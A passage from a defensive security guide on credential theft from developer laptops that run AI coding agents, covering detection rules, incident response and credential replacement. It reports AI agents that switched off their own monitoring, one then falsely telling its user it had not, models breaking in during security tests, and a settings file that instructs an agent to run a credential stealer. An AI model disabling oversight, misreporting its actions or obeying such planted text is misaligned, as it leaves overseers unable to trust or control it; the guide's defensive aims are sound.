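The new-address rule works here because the keys' genuine requests came from the supplier's servers, so a request from a home connection stood out. The rule should compare each request with a list of the organisation's own addresses, not a list of known attackers' addresses. *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes attackers who switched to a new address for almost every request and used more than 220 against one target. A list of attackers' addresses can't be updated fast enough to catch them all, but none of them would be on the organisation's own list.

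The rule fails when a thief works from inside the organisation's systems. Biometric Update notes that the attacker who ran a group of agents in a victim's cloud account could send requests from legitimate addresses. Malicious code that uses a credential on the developer's own laptop can do the same.

The four and seven days that these thieves waited also gave defenders an unusually long time to respond. Microsoft disclosed a case in November 2026 in which an AI agent searched public GitHub, found a leaked secret and signed in to a company's cloud account. Five minutes after the search began, it was taking data from the company's store of secrets, according to Help Net Security. Some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, and it corrected them in about 28 seconds. A member of staff who opened an alert 15 minutes after the search began would have been too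 late to prevent the theft.

If only servers use a key, the organisation should block its use from unlisted network addresses, not just raise an alert. AWS and some other providers let customers restrict a key to listed addresses, and Palo Alto Networks recommends such boundaries against the resale of stolen AI access. If a thief then tests the key from another address, the test fails and the failure serves as the alert.

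#### Alerts on account changes

Some changes to an account are rare enough to deserve an alert every time. In several thefts that Mandiant investigated, the attackers switched on AI services that had been off in the victim's account. Other attackers created new accounts to keep their access, and disguised one of them as a tool for reducing bills. Removing a spending limit, creating a key and disabling a log should also trigger an alert.

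Providers also send warnings. Wiz's *A new type of long-lived key on AWS* explains that when AWS learns of a long-term Bedrock key in a public GitHub repository, it restricts the account behind the key and emails the customer's main account address. In many companies, that address belongs to whoever first opened the account, so an administrator should check that somebody still reads it.

### How many alarms are false

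Credential thefts, like malicious skills, are rare enough that most alarms can be false. Suppose a company has 200 developers, and each works from an unfamiliar network, such as a hotel's, twice a month. A rule that raises an alarm whenever someone uses a laptop's credentials from a new network address would raise 4,800 false alarms a year. If thieves steal two credentials a year and the rule catches both, only about one alarm in 2,400 is real.

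The table compares this rule with others at the same company. The figures are invented, but rare thefts would have a similar effect with different figures.

| Rule | False alarms a year | Thefts caught, of two | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| New address, laptop credentials | 4,800 | 2 | 1 in 2,401 |
| New address and a program the user has never run | 96 | 2 | 1 in 49 |
| New address, keys that only the credential broker uses | 4 | 2 | 1 in 3 |
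| Canary credentials | 10 | 1 | 1 in 11 |

Requiring an unfamiliar program as a second sign removes 98% of the false alarms in this example, assuming that one harmless alarm in 50 also involves one. But a thief can imitate a common program's name, so in practice the rule would miss some thefts. The broker helps more because every genuine request comes from one place, and a false alarm occurs only when somebody moves the broker or changes its network.

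Staff can set off canary credentials by accident, although GitGuardian's promotional article says that canaries have almost no false positives because nobody has a legitimate reason to use one. At Grafana Labs, a handful of staff set canaries off while exploring, before the company had announced them. The company asked them why they had used the credentials and closed the alerts quickly. Announcing canaries reduces such accidents but may warn a dishonest employee. Canaries in public repositories cause more false alarms, because automated scanners from all over the internet test whatever they find there.

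Alerts from canaries, the broker's keys and account changes are rare enough that each one can wake somebody at night. When a laptop connects from an unfamiliar network, the organisation can record it without sending an alert, and check the record if another sign points to the same person.

### Secrets inside the records

A central store of transcripts is a target. Cursor's attacker found working credentials in transcripts that a supplier held, and METR's exposed database was part of its public transcript viewer. Warp, which makes an AI coding tool, disclosed a breach of its agent logs in October. Records of started programs can also contain secrets, because they often include the full command and any key typed into it.

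An organisation can remove most secrets before they reach the store:

1. It can collect less. Routine monitoring needs the time, the program, the file's name and the destination of a connection, but rarely the contents of the file.
2. It can mask secrets on the laptop, before the record leaves. A search for known formats catches GitHub and AWS keys, which begin with fixed letters. Passwords have no fixed format, so the search also needs the actual values, as Willison's scanner does, and should run only where those values already are.
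3. It can replace each secret with a fingerprint, a code computed from the secret and a second key that the organisation stores elsewhere. The same token always produces the same code, so an investigator can follow it through the logs without seeing it. Grafana Labs similarly advises logging a token's identifier and never the token.
4. It can test the masking by having an agent read a new dummy secret, then searching the central store for it.

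Masking will miss some secrets, so the organisation should also limit who can read full transcripts and how long it keeps them. Claude Code's default of 30 days is a reasonable maximum. The organisation should keep the masked records for at least a year, because thieves may wait before using a stolen credential. The Red Hat credential went unused for 49 days after it was first seen, so under a 30-day limit a transcript from the day of the theft would have been deleted before the attack began.

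## The first hours after a suspected theft

A thief can use a stolen credential within a minute, so an organisation has to start limiting the damage before it knows exactly what happened. It can do that only if it has already decided who may act and how.

### What to prepare

One named person should be able to take a laptop off the network, suspend an account and revoke a credential without asking anybody, and a deputy should cover nights and holidays. The organisation's written policy should grant them this authority. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61 revision 3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current guidance on incident response, describes such a policy as specifying which roles may confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment.

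Nx withdrew the poisoned extension quickly, but according to Hsu, it took until 13:58, 82 minutes after the warning email, to cut off the contributor whose account had published it. The thief might have uploaded another version in between.

The named person should act on suspicion, because a wrong call delays one developer by a few hours. Management can still make the decisions that affect customers, such as whether to shut down a production service.

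Each credential in the inventory also needs a written revocation procedure that states who can revoke the credential, how soon revocation takes effect, and what else will stop working. Somebody should test the procedure by using a spare credential, revoking it and trying it again. On the sample laptop, this test would show that an administrator may be unable to revoke the GitHub token once the laptop is offline, because the token's text may exist only there. The developer can instead revoke it from their GitHub account settings on another computer.

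The contact list should have phone numbers for each service's administrator, the main suppliers' security teams, an outside forensics firm and a lawyer, who will know the legal deadlines for reporting. Staff should be able to read it without a company login. The team should also keep a clean computer ready, and plan to talk by phone or in a new chat channel that excludes the affected account, because a thief with that account's chat token could otherwise follow the response as it happens.

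### A rehearsal

In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an invented incident without touching real systems. The Scottish Government found that 58% of the public-sector organisations it asked had held one in the past year. Ransomware was the scenario in 79 tabletop exercises and a supply-chain attack in only 29, so many teams have probably never practised responding to a compromised extension.

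Wiz's *Cloud-native tabletop exercises* suggests allowing 90 minutes for a single scenario, sending a short briefing document a few days earlier, and stating clearly that nobody is being scored. During the exercise, the organiser reveals new events one at a time, and the group decides what to do after each. CISA (2024) offers a free manual for an exercise about compromised open-source software, one of more than 100 that organisations can adapt (CISA, 2023).

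An exercise based on the sample laptop could use these events:

1. At 10:00 a security company reports that an extension on the approved list carried a credential stealer from 09:10 to 09:50. Who can say which laptops received it?
2. The sample laptop did, but the person with authority to cut it off is on a flight. Who acts?
3. The developer, trying to help, is about to revoke the GitHub token and restart the laptop. Should anyone stop them?
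4. At 10:40 GitHub's logs show somebody copying repositories in the developer's name. What does the team revoke first, and from which computer?
5. A customer phones to ask whether their data is safe. Who answers?

At the end of the discussion, the team should assign an owner and a deadline to each question that nobody could answer. It should then time a real revocation of a dummy credential, because discussion alone can't uncover problems such as an expired administrator login.

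### How NIST and CoSAI organise the work

NIST's previous guidance, from 2012, described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. Most incidents then took a day or two. Nelson and colleagues write that recovery now often takes weeks or months, so teams should share lessons during an incident as well as after it. Their revision has six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself.

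The revision has no step-by-step procedure because NIST decided that the technical details change too often for a fixed document. It does tell responders to rank incidents by risk instead of handling them in order of arrival, and to weigh a quick recovery against a more thorough investigation.

*AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), applies the same six functions to AI systems. Much of it concerns organisations that run their own AI services, with threats such as poisoned training data, but some of it applies to agents on laptops. CoSAI recommends disabling an agent's tools to contain an incident, logging every tool the agent calls, and holding tabletop exercises every quarter.

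Two of CoSAI's recommendations don't suit a stolen credential. Its table of responsibilities has the incident commander consult lawyers before taking a model offline, which makes sense for a service with customers but would delay disconnecting a laptop. CoSAI also recommends making forensic copies before containing the incident, which gives a credential stealer that is still running more time to send data out. Disconnecting a laptop but leaving it switched on loses very little evidence.

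### From the alert to the wider search

The response starts with a message to staff. Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* describes the software company's response to the TanStack malware in May 2026. Infinum explained the attack to all its engineers and asked them not to revoke tokens or stop programs until the security team had checked their machines. It then scanned every computer at once through its device management system and found none infected. Infinum advises against asking engineers to check their own computers, because some will answer late and others may make matters worse.

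To find out whether a malicious version of an extension ran, responders can check the install records, which should show which laptops had it and when. A laptop that has the clean version now may have had the malicious one an hour ago, and some malware deletes its own traces, so a scan that finds nothing doesn't prove that a laptop is safe.

An attack on a package may also affect people who never installed it. In August 2026 an attacker put malware in keyv and cacheable, two widely used families of npm packages. The attacker also changed the project's settings for VS Code and Claude Code so that the malware ran when somebody opened the folder (Marinho, 2026, *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*). This could affect an engineer who copied the code to investigate the attack, or an agent sent to look at it. The team should therefore ask who opened the project as well as who installed the package. If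 the answer isn't clear within ten minutes, the team should assume that the malware ran.

**The laptop should be disconnected from the network.** Many companies' security software can do this remotely. Otherwise, someone should turn off the wireless connection, unplug any network cable and check that the laptop doesn't join a phone's hotspot. The laptop should stay on and plugged in, because its memory may hold evidence that is lost at shutdown. If the agent runs on a remote machine, that machine needs isolating too.

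**Saving evidence.** The responder copies the computer's memory and list of running programs before the disk, because they disappear first. The disk copy should include the extension's files and the agent's transcripts and memory files. Meanwhile, a colleague exports the logs from GitHub and the cloud provider. In the August attack, the malware left a folder containing the stolen token, a command supplied by the attacker and a start time. Marinho notes that the start time shows when the exposure began, and warns responders never to run the command.

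The responder records each copy's checksum, when it was made and who made it. Nelson and colleagues say formal procedures for legal evidence may not be necessary in every case, since most malware incidents don't lead to prosecution. The copies contain working secrets, so few people should have access to them. A small organisation without forensic skills can leave the laptop on but disconnected from the network until a specialist arrives.

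After making the copies, the responder stops the malicious programs and disables whatever restarts them. Uninstalling the package is not enough. Akamai reports that the TanStack malware added itself to Claude Code's hooks and VS Code's automatic tasks, and these entries remain after the package is uninstalled.

**Responders should use a clean computer to revoke the credentials that could do the most damage.** Malware on the affected laptop could read the replacement credentials, or use the administrator's session while it is open there. A second person can do this while the first is still saving evidence.

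Responders should search every laptop for the same extension version and leftover files. Nelson and colleagues warn that a team that checks only the known victim may leave the attacker on another computer indefinitely. Responders should also search the service logs for any use of the stolen credentials since the exposure began. After the GitHub breach, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised checking build system logs for unexpected copying of repositories, unauthorised administrative actions and suspicious changes, especially by bot accounts.

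### Whether to revoke or isolate first

The case for revoking first is that the thief can keep copying code or creating credentials while the token works, including during the two hours a responder might spend copying a disk.

Following the usual advice to revoke a stolen credential at once can also cause damage. According to Infinum, the TanStack malware installed a background program that checked every 60 seconds whether the stolen GitHub token still worked. If GitHub rejected the token, the program deleted the user's entire home folder.

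#### How good the evidence for the trap is

Infinum decoded the malware and found the delete command in the part that installs the watcher. Akamai describes the same behaviour, and Penligent cites similar reports from the security companies Snyk and Mend. These details come mainly from outside analysts, not from TanStack's own account of the attack. prosperinai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* adds that a fault in the first version made the deletion fail on modern Linux, and that Wiz later saw an updated version.

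The code is therefore good evidence that the trap exists, but Infinum had no infected machines and never saw it go off. Other groups can also use the worm, because Akamai reports that its code became public on 12 May.

The August malware had a similar watcher. When the token stopped working, it ran whatever command the attacker had supplied. Marinho says nobody can tell in advance what that command would do, because the attacker can change it remotely.

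#### Why isolation solves most of the problem

The watcher reacts when GitHub rejects the token. Disconnecting the laptop prevents this, because GitHub's response can't reach it, and also stops the malware from sending out more data. Marinho therefore recommends isolating the laptop first, then saving the evidence and removing the watcher before anyone revokes a token. In a video carried by Truth in IT, Snyk also says to disable the watcher before revoking tokens. Infinum planned to wait for a forensic copy of the machine.

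Marinho's own explanation suggests that the wait is unnecessary. Once the laptop is offline, the watcher can't find out that the token has stopped working, so a colleague can revoke it immediately from another computer. Three conditions apply:

- The laptop has to stay offline until somebody removes the watcher, because the first check after reconnecting would fail and set off the trap.
- No other infected machine should have a watcher for the same token. A developer who uses two computers may need both isolated.
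- The isolation should drop connections silently. If a company firewall answers blocked requests with an error page, the watcher might treat that as a rejection.

An administrator can also protect the company's code without revoking the token, by removing the developer from the company's GitHub organisation. This closes the organisation's private repositories to both the token and the SSH key. According to Penligent, Snyk found that the watcher queries GitHub for the user the token belongs to. The token remains valid after the removal, so the watcher should still get a normal response. This works only if the developer uses an ordinary GitHub account. If the company manages the account and suspends it, the token will fail too. A team can test this in advance with a spare account.

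A responder can apply the following rule:

1. If the laptop can be offline within five minutes, disconnect it before touching any credential.
2. Then revoke the most damaging credentials from another computer at once, without waiting for copies or cleaning.
3. If nobody can disconnect the laptop in time, remove the developer from the GitHub organisation and revoke everything except the GitHub token, the only credential that the known watchers check.
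4. If the thief is still doing damage with that token, revoke it too. The team can restore most of a home folder from backups and repositories, but it can't take back stolen data.

The known watchers stop after 24 hours. If the TanStack malware installed one on the Nx contributor's laptop, it would have expired by 12 May, six days before Nx cut off the contributor's access. Responders can't assume a watcher has expired, though, because malware that starts again may install a new one.

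### What Nx, GitHub and METR did first

| | Nx | GitHub | METR, after the theft of its model key |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | Withdrew the poisoned extension | Removed the extension and isolated the employee's computer | Revoked all of the researcher's access |
| Next | Cut off the contributor's access, 82 minutes after the warning | Replaced its most powerful secrets that day and the next | Stopped the researcher's server and copied its disk |
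| Later | Published a warning after 4 hours 25 minutes and began replacing tokens after 6 hours 11 minutes | Checked that the replacements had worked and kept monitoring | Replaced the server's credentials, then copied and wiped the researcher's laptop |

Nx, GitHub and METR each began with whatever was doing the most harm. Nx was distributing malware to its users, so withdrawing the extension protected the most people. GitHub had a thief operating through an employee's computer. METR found its theft after three weeks, when a few more minutes made little difference to the total loss. Stopping a server discards what is in its memory, but the attacker's extra SSH key would still have been on the disk. METR's security consultant, Calif, separately confirmed that the attacker had taken only the one key.

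METR went much further in May, after a warning that attackers were targeting its systems. It turned off nearly all its public services, and internal access to sensitive data, while it investigated. After a few days it restored the service behind its exposed database without noticing the flaw. The attackers did not try that service again, but the case shows why an organisation should review each service before restoring it.

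#### Nx's clean-up instructions

Hsu published instructions for people who had the poisoned Nx Console. They contain five steps, each with a practical reason.

1. Assume that the machine is compromised if Nx Console could have updated itself between 12:30 and 13:09 UTC on 18 May, since the download counts can't rule anyone out.
2. Install version 18.100.0 or later, so that the malicious version doesn't run again the next time the editor opens.
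3. Look for what the malware left behind. On a Mac, this included a hidden remote-control program and a job that restarted it. On Linux, the malware also tried to change the file that decides who can act as an administrator. Replacing the extension removes none of this.
4. Replace every credential that was on the disk or in an environment variable, or that a signed-in tool could have issued. Nobody can tell afterwards which ones the malware copied.
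5. Consider rebuilding the machine after replacing the credentials, in case the malware left something that isn't on the list.

Replacing the credentials before rebuilding the machine gives the thief less time to use them, but the instructions don't include disconnecting the machine or working from another one. Without those precautions, the remote-control program could steal the new credentials too. Marinho says any machine on which malware definitely ran needs a rebuild, because a list of known traces may be incomplete.

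The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security told anyone who found the extension to replace credentials exposed between 11 and 20 May, a much longer period than Nx's 39 minutes. The longer period starts with the TanStack attack, so it also covers people affected by both.

### When the agent did the damage

If an agent deletes data or uses a credential that nobody gave it, there may be no thief and no malware, and the response is narrower than for a theft. The developer ends the agent's session, and an administrator suspends the agent's own account and its access through the credential broker. The developer can usually keep working. Nobody should ask the agent to repair the damage until the team understands what happened, because a repair can overwrite evidence.

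The team then copies the transcript, the agent's memory files, its permission settings, the name and version of the model, and the logs of any MCP servers it used. CoSAI explains that a model generally won't produce the same answer twice, even from the same input, so running the task again won't reconstruct the incident. If the transcript shows that the agent followed an instruction in a file or web page, the team should remove that text from other agents' reach before anyone restarts the task.

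The agent's own account of events is weak evidence. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers two cases that OpenAI described in October. In the first, an agent doing a repair turned off automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching chat history, and took this as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the second, an agent moving a program to a new system removed its monitoring connection to match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it hadn't. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

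The first of those cases also means that a lack of alerts doesn't prove that nothing happened. An investigator should compare what the agent reports with records that the agent could not change:

| Claim by the agent | Record to check |
|---|---|
| It changed only the files in its task | The repository's history |
| It did not use the production password | The database's login records |
| It left monitoring switched on | The monitoring settings, and whether a test alert arrives |
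| It sent nothing outside the company | The network proxy's log |

A transcript records the agent's messages and the commands it ran. The commands are better evidence than the messages, but the agent may have access to a copy on the laptop, so the investigator should use the central copy where there is one. Old transcripts can also reveal incidents that nobody noticed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed stored transcripts and discovered break-ins that its models had committed during security tests.

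Agents can help read the evidence, as they did at METR. CoSAI cautions that attackers can also target AI forensic tools, and recommends running these tools in an isolated environment. A planted instruction that misled the first agent could also mislead the investigating agent, so the investigating agent should have no credentials and no network access except to its model.

### A timeline for the sample laptop

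Suppose a malicious extension has run on the sample laptop in its starting state, with the vault open and all twelve credentials accessible. The alert arrives at 10:00. The last column counts the credentials a thief can still use to access something at the company.

| Time | What the team has done | Credentials still usable |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Disconnected the laptop, removed the developer from the GitHub organisation, disabled the permanent cloud key, ended the temporary cloud sessions and suspended the developer's password-manager account | 8 |
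| One hour | Revoked the GitHub token, SSH key, publishing token, chat token and AI model key, removed the Kubernetes permissions, signed the coding agent out everywhere, copied the laptop's memory and scanned the other laptops | 3 |
| Four hours | Changed the database password, revoked the payment test key, copied the disk, read the GitHub and cloud logs back to the time of the theft and changed the production passwords in the vault | 1 |
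| One day | Changed the remaining passwords in the vault, given the developer a new laptop and repeated the scan for late arrivals | 0 |

The passwords in the vault take longest to deal with because suspending the account doesn't cancel any that a thief has already copied, so each one has to be changed. A team that can't change them all within a day should leave the least important until last and monitor the accounts they open in the meantime.

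The database password can wait a few hours because it is useless outside the company's network and changing it interrupts every application that uses it. The Kubernetes permissions have to be revoked earlier because they might let a thief reach the database from inside that network.

Even a 15-minute response would have been too slow to stop the agent-run theft that Microsoft disclosed in November. The team therefore can't assume that quick revocation kept a credential safe, and needs the logs to find out whether the thief created new accounts or keys.

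The team has much less to do if the organisation has already moved most credentials off the laptop. Within 15 minutes, it could disconnect the machine, suspend its access to the credential broker, end the cloud session and sign the agent out. It would then only need to change the vault's passwords.

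## Replacing every exposed secret and checking that the attacker is out

By the end of the first day, a thief can no longer use any of the sample laptop's twelve credentials. The thief may still hold other credentials, because some of the twelve give access to systems that contain more keys and passwords. The thief may also have added a way back in that needs none of the stolen credentials. The team has to deal with both before closing the incident.

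### Which credentials count as exposed

After the Nx Console theft, Help Net Security reported, the extension's maintainers told users to replace "every credential reachable from the machine". To turn that into a list, the team takes the whole period between the malware's first run and the moment the laptop went offline, and writes down:

- secrets in files, including agent transcripts, old project folders and the terminal's history of typed commands;
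- live sessions, such as browser logins and an unlocked vault;
- refresh tokens;
- credentials that the laptop's logins could have created during that period;
- secrets in other systems that any of these could open.

According to Hsu, the command-line tools for 1Password, Google Cloud, AWS and GitHub can create credentials from an existing login. The new credentials may never be saved to the laptop's disk, so a search of the laptop can miss them. A permanent AWS key, for instance, can start temporary sessions that last up to 36 hours. Disabling the key doesn't end those sessions, so the administrator also has to deny all permissions to the user behind the key until they expire.

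Secrets stored in other systems are easy to miss. On 19 May 2026 an attacker published three malicious versions of Microsoft's Python package durabletask within 35 minutes. According to Wiz's *durabletask*, the attacker had got into a contributor's GitHub account through an earlier attack and extracted the secrets of a repository the contributor could change, including the publishing token. A search of the contributor's computer would probably not have revealed that the token was at risk.

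The team can avoid this by checking which other credentials a thief could read with each one, then doing the same for those until it finds no more. On the sample laptop, the GitHub token gives access to the secrets of automated jobs in 60 repositories and to any keys left in their code. The Kubernetes configuration gives access to the applications' secrets, and the chat token to passwords that colleagues have pasted into messages. The list of twelve credentials could easily grow to a hundred. In an earlier attack on Nx, in August 2025, thieves took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' computers. GitGuardian found that attackers later used the credentials to make 10,767 private repositories public, which exposed another 82,901 secrets, about 35 for each credential originally stolen.

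Logs can show which secrets are urgent to replace. GitHub doesn't display the value of a secret stored for automated jobs, even to an administrator, so an attacker normally has to add or change a job to extract it. If complete logs for the period when the attacker had access show no such change, the team can replace those secrets last.

### Why a new password may not lock the thief out

Changing a password affects future logins. Some services also cancel existing sessions, but many leave tokens, SSH keys and connected applications working. The developer should therefore use the service's option to sign out everywhere, then check that its list of sessions is empty.

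Issuing a new key has the same weakness. AWS lets each user hold two permanent keys at once so that a company can switch from one to the other without interruption. The first key still works after the second is created, so a thief who has the first keeps access until an administrator disables it.

Wiping the computer doesn't cancel a credential either. The open-source developer Ionut-Cristian Florescu rebuilt two computers from scratch in mid-May 2026. On 3 June somebody used a token that GitHub's command-line tool had obtained in January to plant a worm in Florescu's repositories. According to *Miasma worm, Part 2* (Florescu, 2026), GitHub's support staff confirmed from their logs which token was used. Florescu can only infer that the token was stolen in the TanStack attack.

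The clean-up guide Florescu wrote afterwards, *If the Shai-Hulud worm reached your GitHub repos, please read this*, recommends revoking GitHub's authorisation of the whole application, since one authorisation can cover several tokens. It also warns that GitHub can show an error page while the user is revoking access and leave the token working, so the user has to return later and check that the entry has gone.

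If the team has a copy of the old credential, the best check is to try it from a clean computer and confirm that the service refuses it. Scanners can do this for some types of key, but GitGuardian reports that vendors provide no automatic check for about 46% of critical secrets, so somebody has to test those by hand.

### The order of replacement

The team can rank credentials by how much damage each one allows, how easily a thief can use it and how long it will keep working. In the table, each factor scores from 1 to 3, with 0 for a credential that can do no real harm, and the three scores are multiplied together. Quick jobs go before slow ones, so that revocations taking a few minutes don't wait while the team replaces a vault full of passwords.

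The times are estimates for the invented company, and they assume that responders have already suspended the developer's password-manager account.

| Order | Credential | Damage × ease × life | Time to revoke | What stops working, and time to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permanent cloud key | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 2 minutes | Scripts and servers that use the same key; 2 hours |
| 2 | Temporary cloud session | 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 | 2 minutes | Work by everybody under the same role; 5 minutes |
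| 3 | GitHub token | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 5 minutes | The developer's command-line tool; 10 minutes |
| 4 | SSH key | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 2 minutes | Scripts that fetch code with the key; 30 minutes |
| 5 | Package-publishing token | 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 | 2 minutes | Automated releases; 1 hour |
| 6 | Chat token | 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 | 5 minutes | Bots that use the token; 30 minutes |
| 7 | Coding agent's login | 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 | 5 minutes | The agent's connections to other services; 30 minutes |
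| 8 | Kubernetes configuration | 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 | 10 minutes | Deployment scripts that use the same identity; 1 hour |
| 9 | AI model key | 1 × 3 × 3 = 9 | 2 minutes | Applications that share the key; 1 hour |
| 10 | Passwords from the open vault | 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 | 2 hours for production, the rest of the day for others | Systems and colleagues that share a password; done as each one changes |
| 11 | Production database password | 3 × 1 × 3 = 9 | 1 hour | Every application that uses the database; included in the hour |
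| 12 | Payment test key | 0 × 3 × 3 = 0 | 2 minutes | Payment tests; 10 minutes |

One person could finish the first nine in about 35 minutes. The temporary session comes second despite its low score because the cloud administrator can end it while dealing with the permanent key. The database password scores 1 for ease because it works only from the company's network.

The team has to replace the Kubernetes configuration before the database password. The cluster stores that password for the applications, so if the team changed it while the thief could still read the cluster's secrets, the thief would get the new one too. With any store of secrets, the team should shut the thief out before putting new values in.

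Kubernetes also can't cancel a certificate. The administrator instead removes the permissions of the username written in it. The developer's new certificate needs a different username, because restoring the old one's permissions would make the stolen copy work again.

To avoid the outage that changing a database password causes, the team can create a second database account, move the applications to it one at a time, and then close the first account. The exposed password keeps working during the move, so this method suits cases where the login records show no unfamiliar logins. If an attacker is using the password, a short outage does less harm than leaving it active.

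Many services show when each key was last used and from which IP address, which helps to find forgotten scripts before their keys stop working.

### What one missed token cost Grafana Labs

After the TanStack malware ran on its build servers on 11 May, Grafana Labs missed a token belonging to an automated job. The team had judged that job unaffected, as Grafana Labs (2026) explained on 19 May. The attacker first made a malicious change to the company's code 60 hours after the infection and began copying repositories six hours after that.

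The attacker took every Grafana Labs repository. Most of the company's code is public, but the private repositories held internal tools, some features of its paid service, and the names and email addresses of business contacts. Grafana Labs refused to pay the ransom. It found no sign that the attacker had reached customers' production systems.

The second clean-up worked differently. According to Grafana Labs, the team declared the incident at 17:39 UTC on 16 May. These are the times from that point:

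| Time after declaring the incident | Action |
|---|---|
| 1 hour 54 minutes | Suspended or replaced all credentials known to be affected |
| 3 hours 31 minutes | Suspended every GitHub application, affected or not |
| 23 hours 13 minutes | Identified how the attacker had got in |
| 29 hours 44 minutes | Suspended or replaced the last credential the attacker might have reached |

On 11 May the team chose what to replace by judging which jobs the malware had affected, and one wrong judgement left an exposed secret unreplaced. On 16 May it suspended everything the attacker might have reached, almost 20 hours before it knew the cause. The wider approach interrupts more work, but it doesn't depend on a correct diagnosis under pressure.

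Missing the token created far more work than replacing it would have. Grafana Labs froze all but critical code changes for just over eight days. Its engineers scanned 1,200 repositories, audited 280 GitHub applications, and reviewed 2,300 past changes in one critical repository alone.

### What happened at Microsoft

Microsoft withdrew the three malicious durabletask packages on 19 May, soon after a user reported them. On 5 June an attacker added a credential stealer to the project's GitHub repository, apparently through the same contributor's account. Hours later GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within 105 seconds. One of them contained the tool that many customers use to deploy software to Microsoft's cloud, and their automated deployments stopped working.

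TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* reported that Microsoft had apparently never replaced the secrets stolen in May. The evidence is weaker than that wording suggests. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft*, the analysis behind much of the coverage, says only that whoever held the credentials in May "plausibly never fully lost them". Kurmi's *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (2026) lists three possibilities: Microsoft left a working GitHub token in place, the worm reinfected the contributor's computer and stole a new token, or the attacker used somebody else's token and forged the contributor's name.

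Microsoft told The Hacker News (2026) that it had temporarily removed some repositories during an investigation, had since restored some of them, and had notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded affected content. It did not explain in that statement how the attacker got in. Reports that the attacker infected all 73 repositories go beyond the evidence, since GitHub disabled the repositories in bulk and Kurmi documents the malicious change in only one.

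A leftover token is still a plausible explanation. Replacing the publishing token in May would have protected the package but left the contributor's GitHub login working, and the same worm took over several of Florescu's repositories that week through that kind of token. Responders should therefore trace a theft back to the first stolen credential and revoke it, as well as the one used to do the visible damage.

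### How long leaked secrets stay valid

Organisations often fail to replace every exposed secret. For its 2026 report, GitGuardian retested secrets from public GitHub code that had all worked when it first found them.

| Year of the leak | Share still working |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

Most leaked secrets that still work after a year apparently still work three years later. Many of the owners may not know about the leak, so the figures don't show how often teams that discover a theft fail to replace the secrets. GitGuardian says organisations often avoid replacing secrets because they fear an outage, and that they lack a repeatable procedure. The August 2025 attack on Nx is closer to a theft of secrets from a laptop. More than 1,100 of the 2,349 credentials stolen in it still worked when GitGuardian examined them.

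### What an attacker can leave behind

Persistence is whatever an attacker leaves behind to regain access after the first entry point is closed. Revoking the stolen credentials doesn't remove it, so the team has to search for it separately.

| Place | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Laptop | Programs set to start by themselves, new SSH keys that allow remote login, and changes to who counts as an administrator |
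| GitHub account | SSH keys, tokens and authorised applications added since the exposure began |
| GitHub repositories | New collaborators, new deploy keys, and changed workflow files (the definitions of automated jobs) on every branch |
| Cloud account | New users, keys and roles, and permissions given to outside accounts |
| Coding agent | New or altered hooks, MCP servers, skills, memory files and saved permissions |

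A deploy key is an SSH key that belongs to one repository instead of a person, so it keeps working after the person who added it has left. Hsu lists the places on a laptop to search for programs that start automatically. On a Mac these are the LaunchAgents folders, and on Windows they are scheduled tasks, the Startup folder and the "Run" entries in the registry.

#### Access to GitHub that outlasts the token

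A thief can use a stolen GitHub token to add a second credential before anybody revokes the first. In June 2026 the security company Knostic found a VS Code extension that was written to do this and posed as a helper for colour themes. VS Code lets extensions share a GitHub login, so if the user has already signed in for a tool such as GitHub Copilot, another extension may get a token without any prompt. According to Isaschar's *Revoking Your Token Won't Save You*, the extension's operator ran a server that generated a pair of SSH keys for each victim and kept the private one. The extension then tried to add the public key to the victim's GitHub account under the name "vscode-recovery".

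An attacker with such a key could keep copying and changing code even after the victim had uninstalled the extension, revoked the token and changed the password.

Nobody installed this extension before it was removed from the marketplace. Knostic studied its code and confirmed that the server was producing keys, but never saw an attack succeed. The attack might have failed at the last step, because adding an SSH key requires a GitHub permission that isn't among the four the extension requested. But GitHub's command-line tool does request that permission when a user lets it upload an SSH key during login, so a thief who stole the resulting token could add a key in the same way.

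It is safer to revoke the token before deleting the unfamiliar SSH key, because a thief who still has a working token could add another key. Isaschar recommends the opposite order. The developer also has to open the list of SSH keys in GitHub's settings and account for each one. Searching for a known fingerprint won't help, because every victim's key is different.

#### Settings files and forged history

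The change to Microsoft's durabletask repository added five files: the credential stealer and four settings files for Claude Code, Gemini CLI (Google's coding agent), Cursor and VS Code. Three of the settings files started the stealer automatically when somebody opened the project or began an agent session. The Cursor file contained only an English sentence telling the agent that running the script was a necessary part of the set-up. A scanner that looks for malicious commands could easily miss it.

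Memory files and skills can also carry malicious instructions. If malware adds a note telling the agent to always fetch packages from a certain address, the agent may follow it weeks after the clean-up, in a project that was never infected. The simplest remedy is to save the evidence, delete the agent's settings folder and set the agent up again from the organisation's own copy.

Responders should search repositories by content, because the attacker can forge a change's author and date. Florescu first noticed changes that appeared to come from a GitHub bot. A later scan found more on side branches, under Florescu's own name and dated as early as November 2023. The stealer always had the same file name, so searching every branch for that file found all the malicious changes. The person searching should download the repository's history without unpacking the files, and should not open the project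 in an editor or agent.

Undoing a malicious change in the usual way leaves it in the repository's history. Florescu removed the change from the history and asked GitHub to delete the remaining copies, which can survive in other people's forks (linked copies of a repository).

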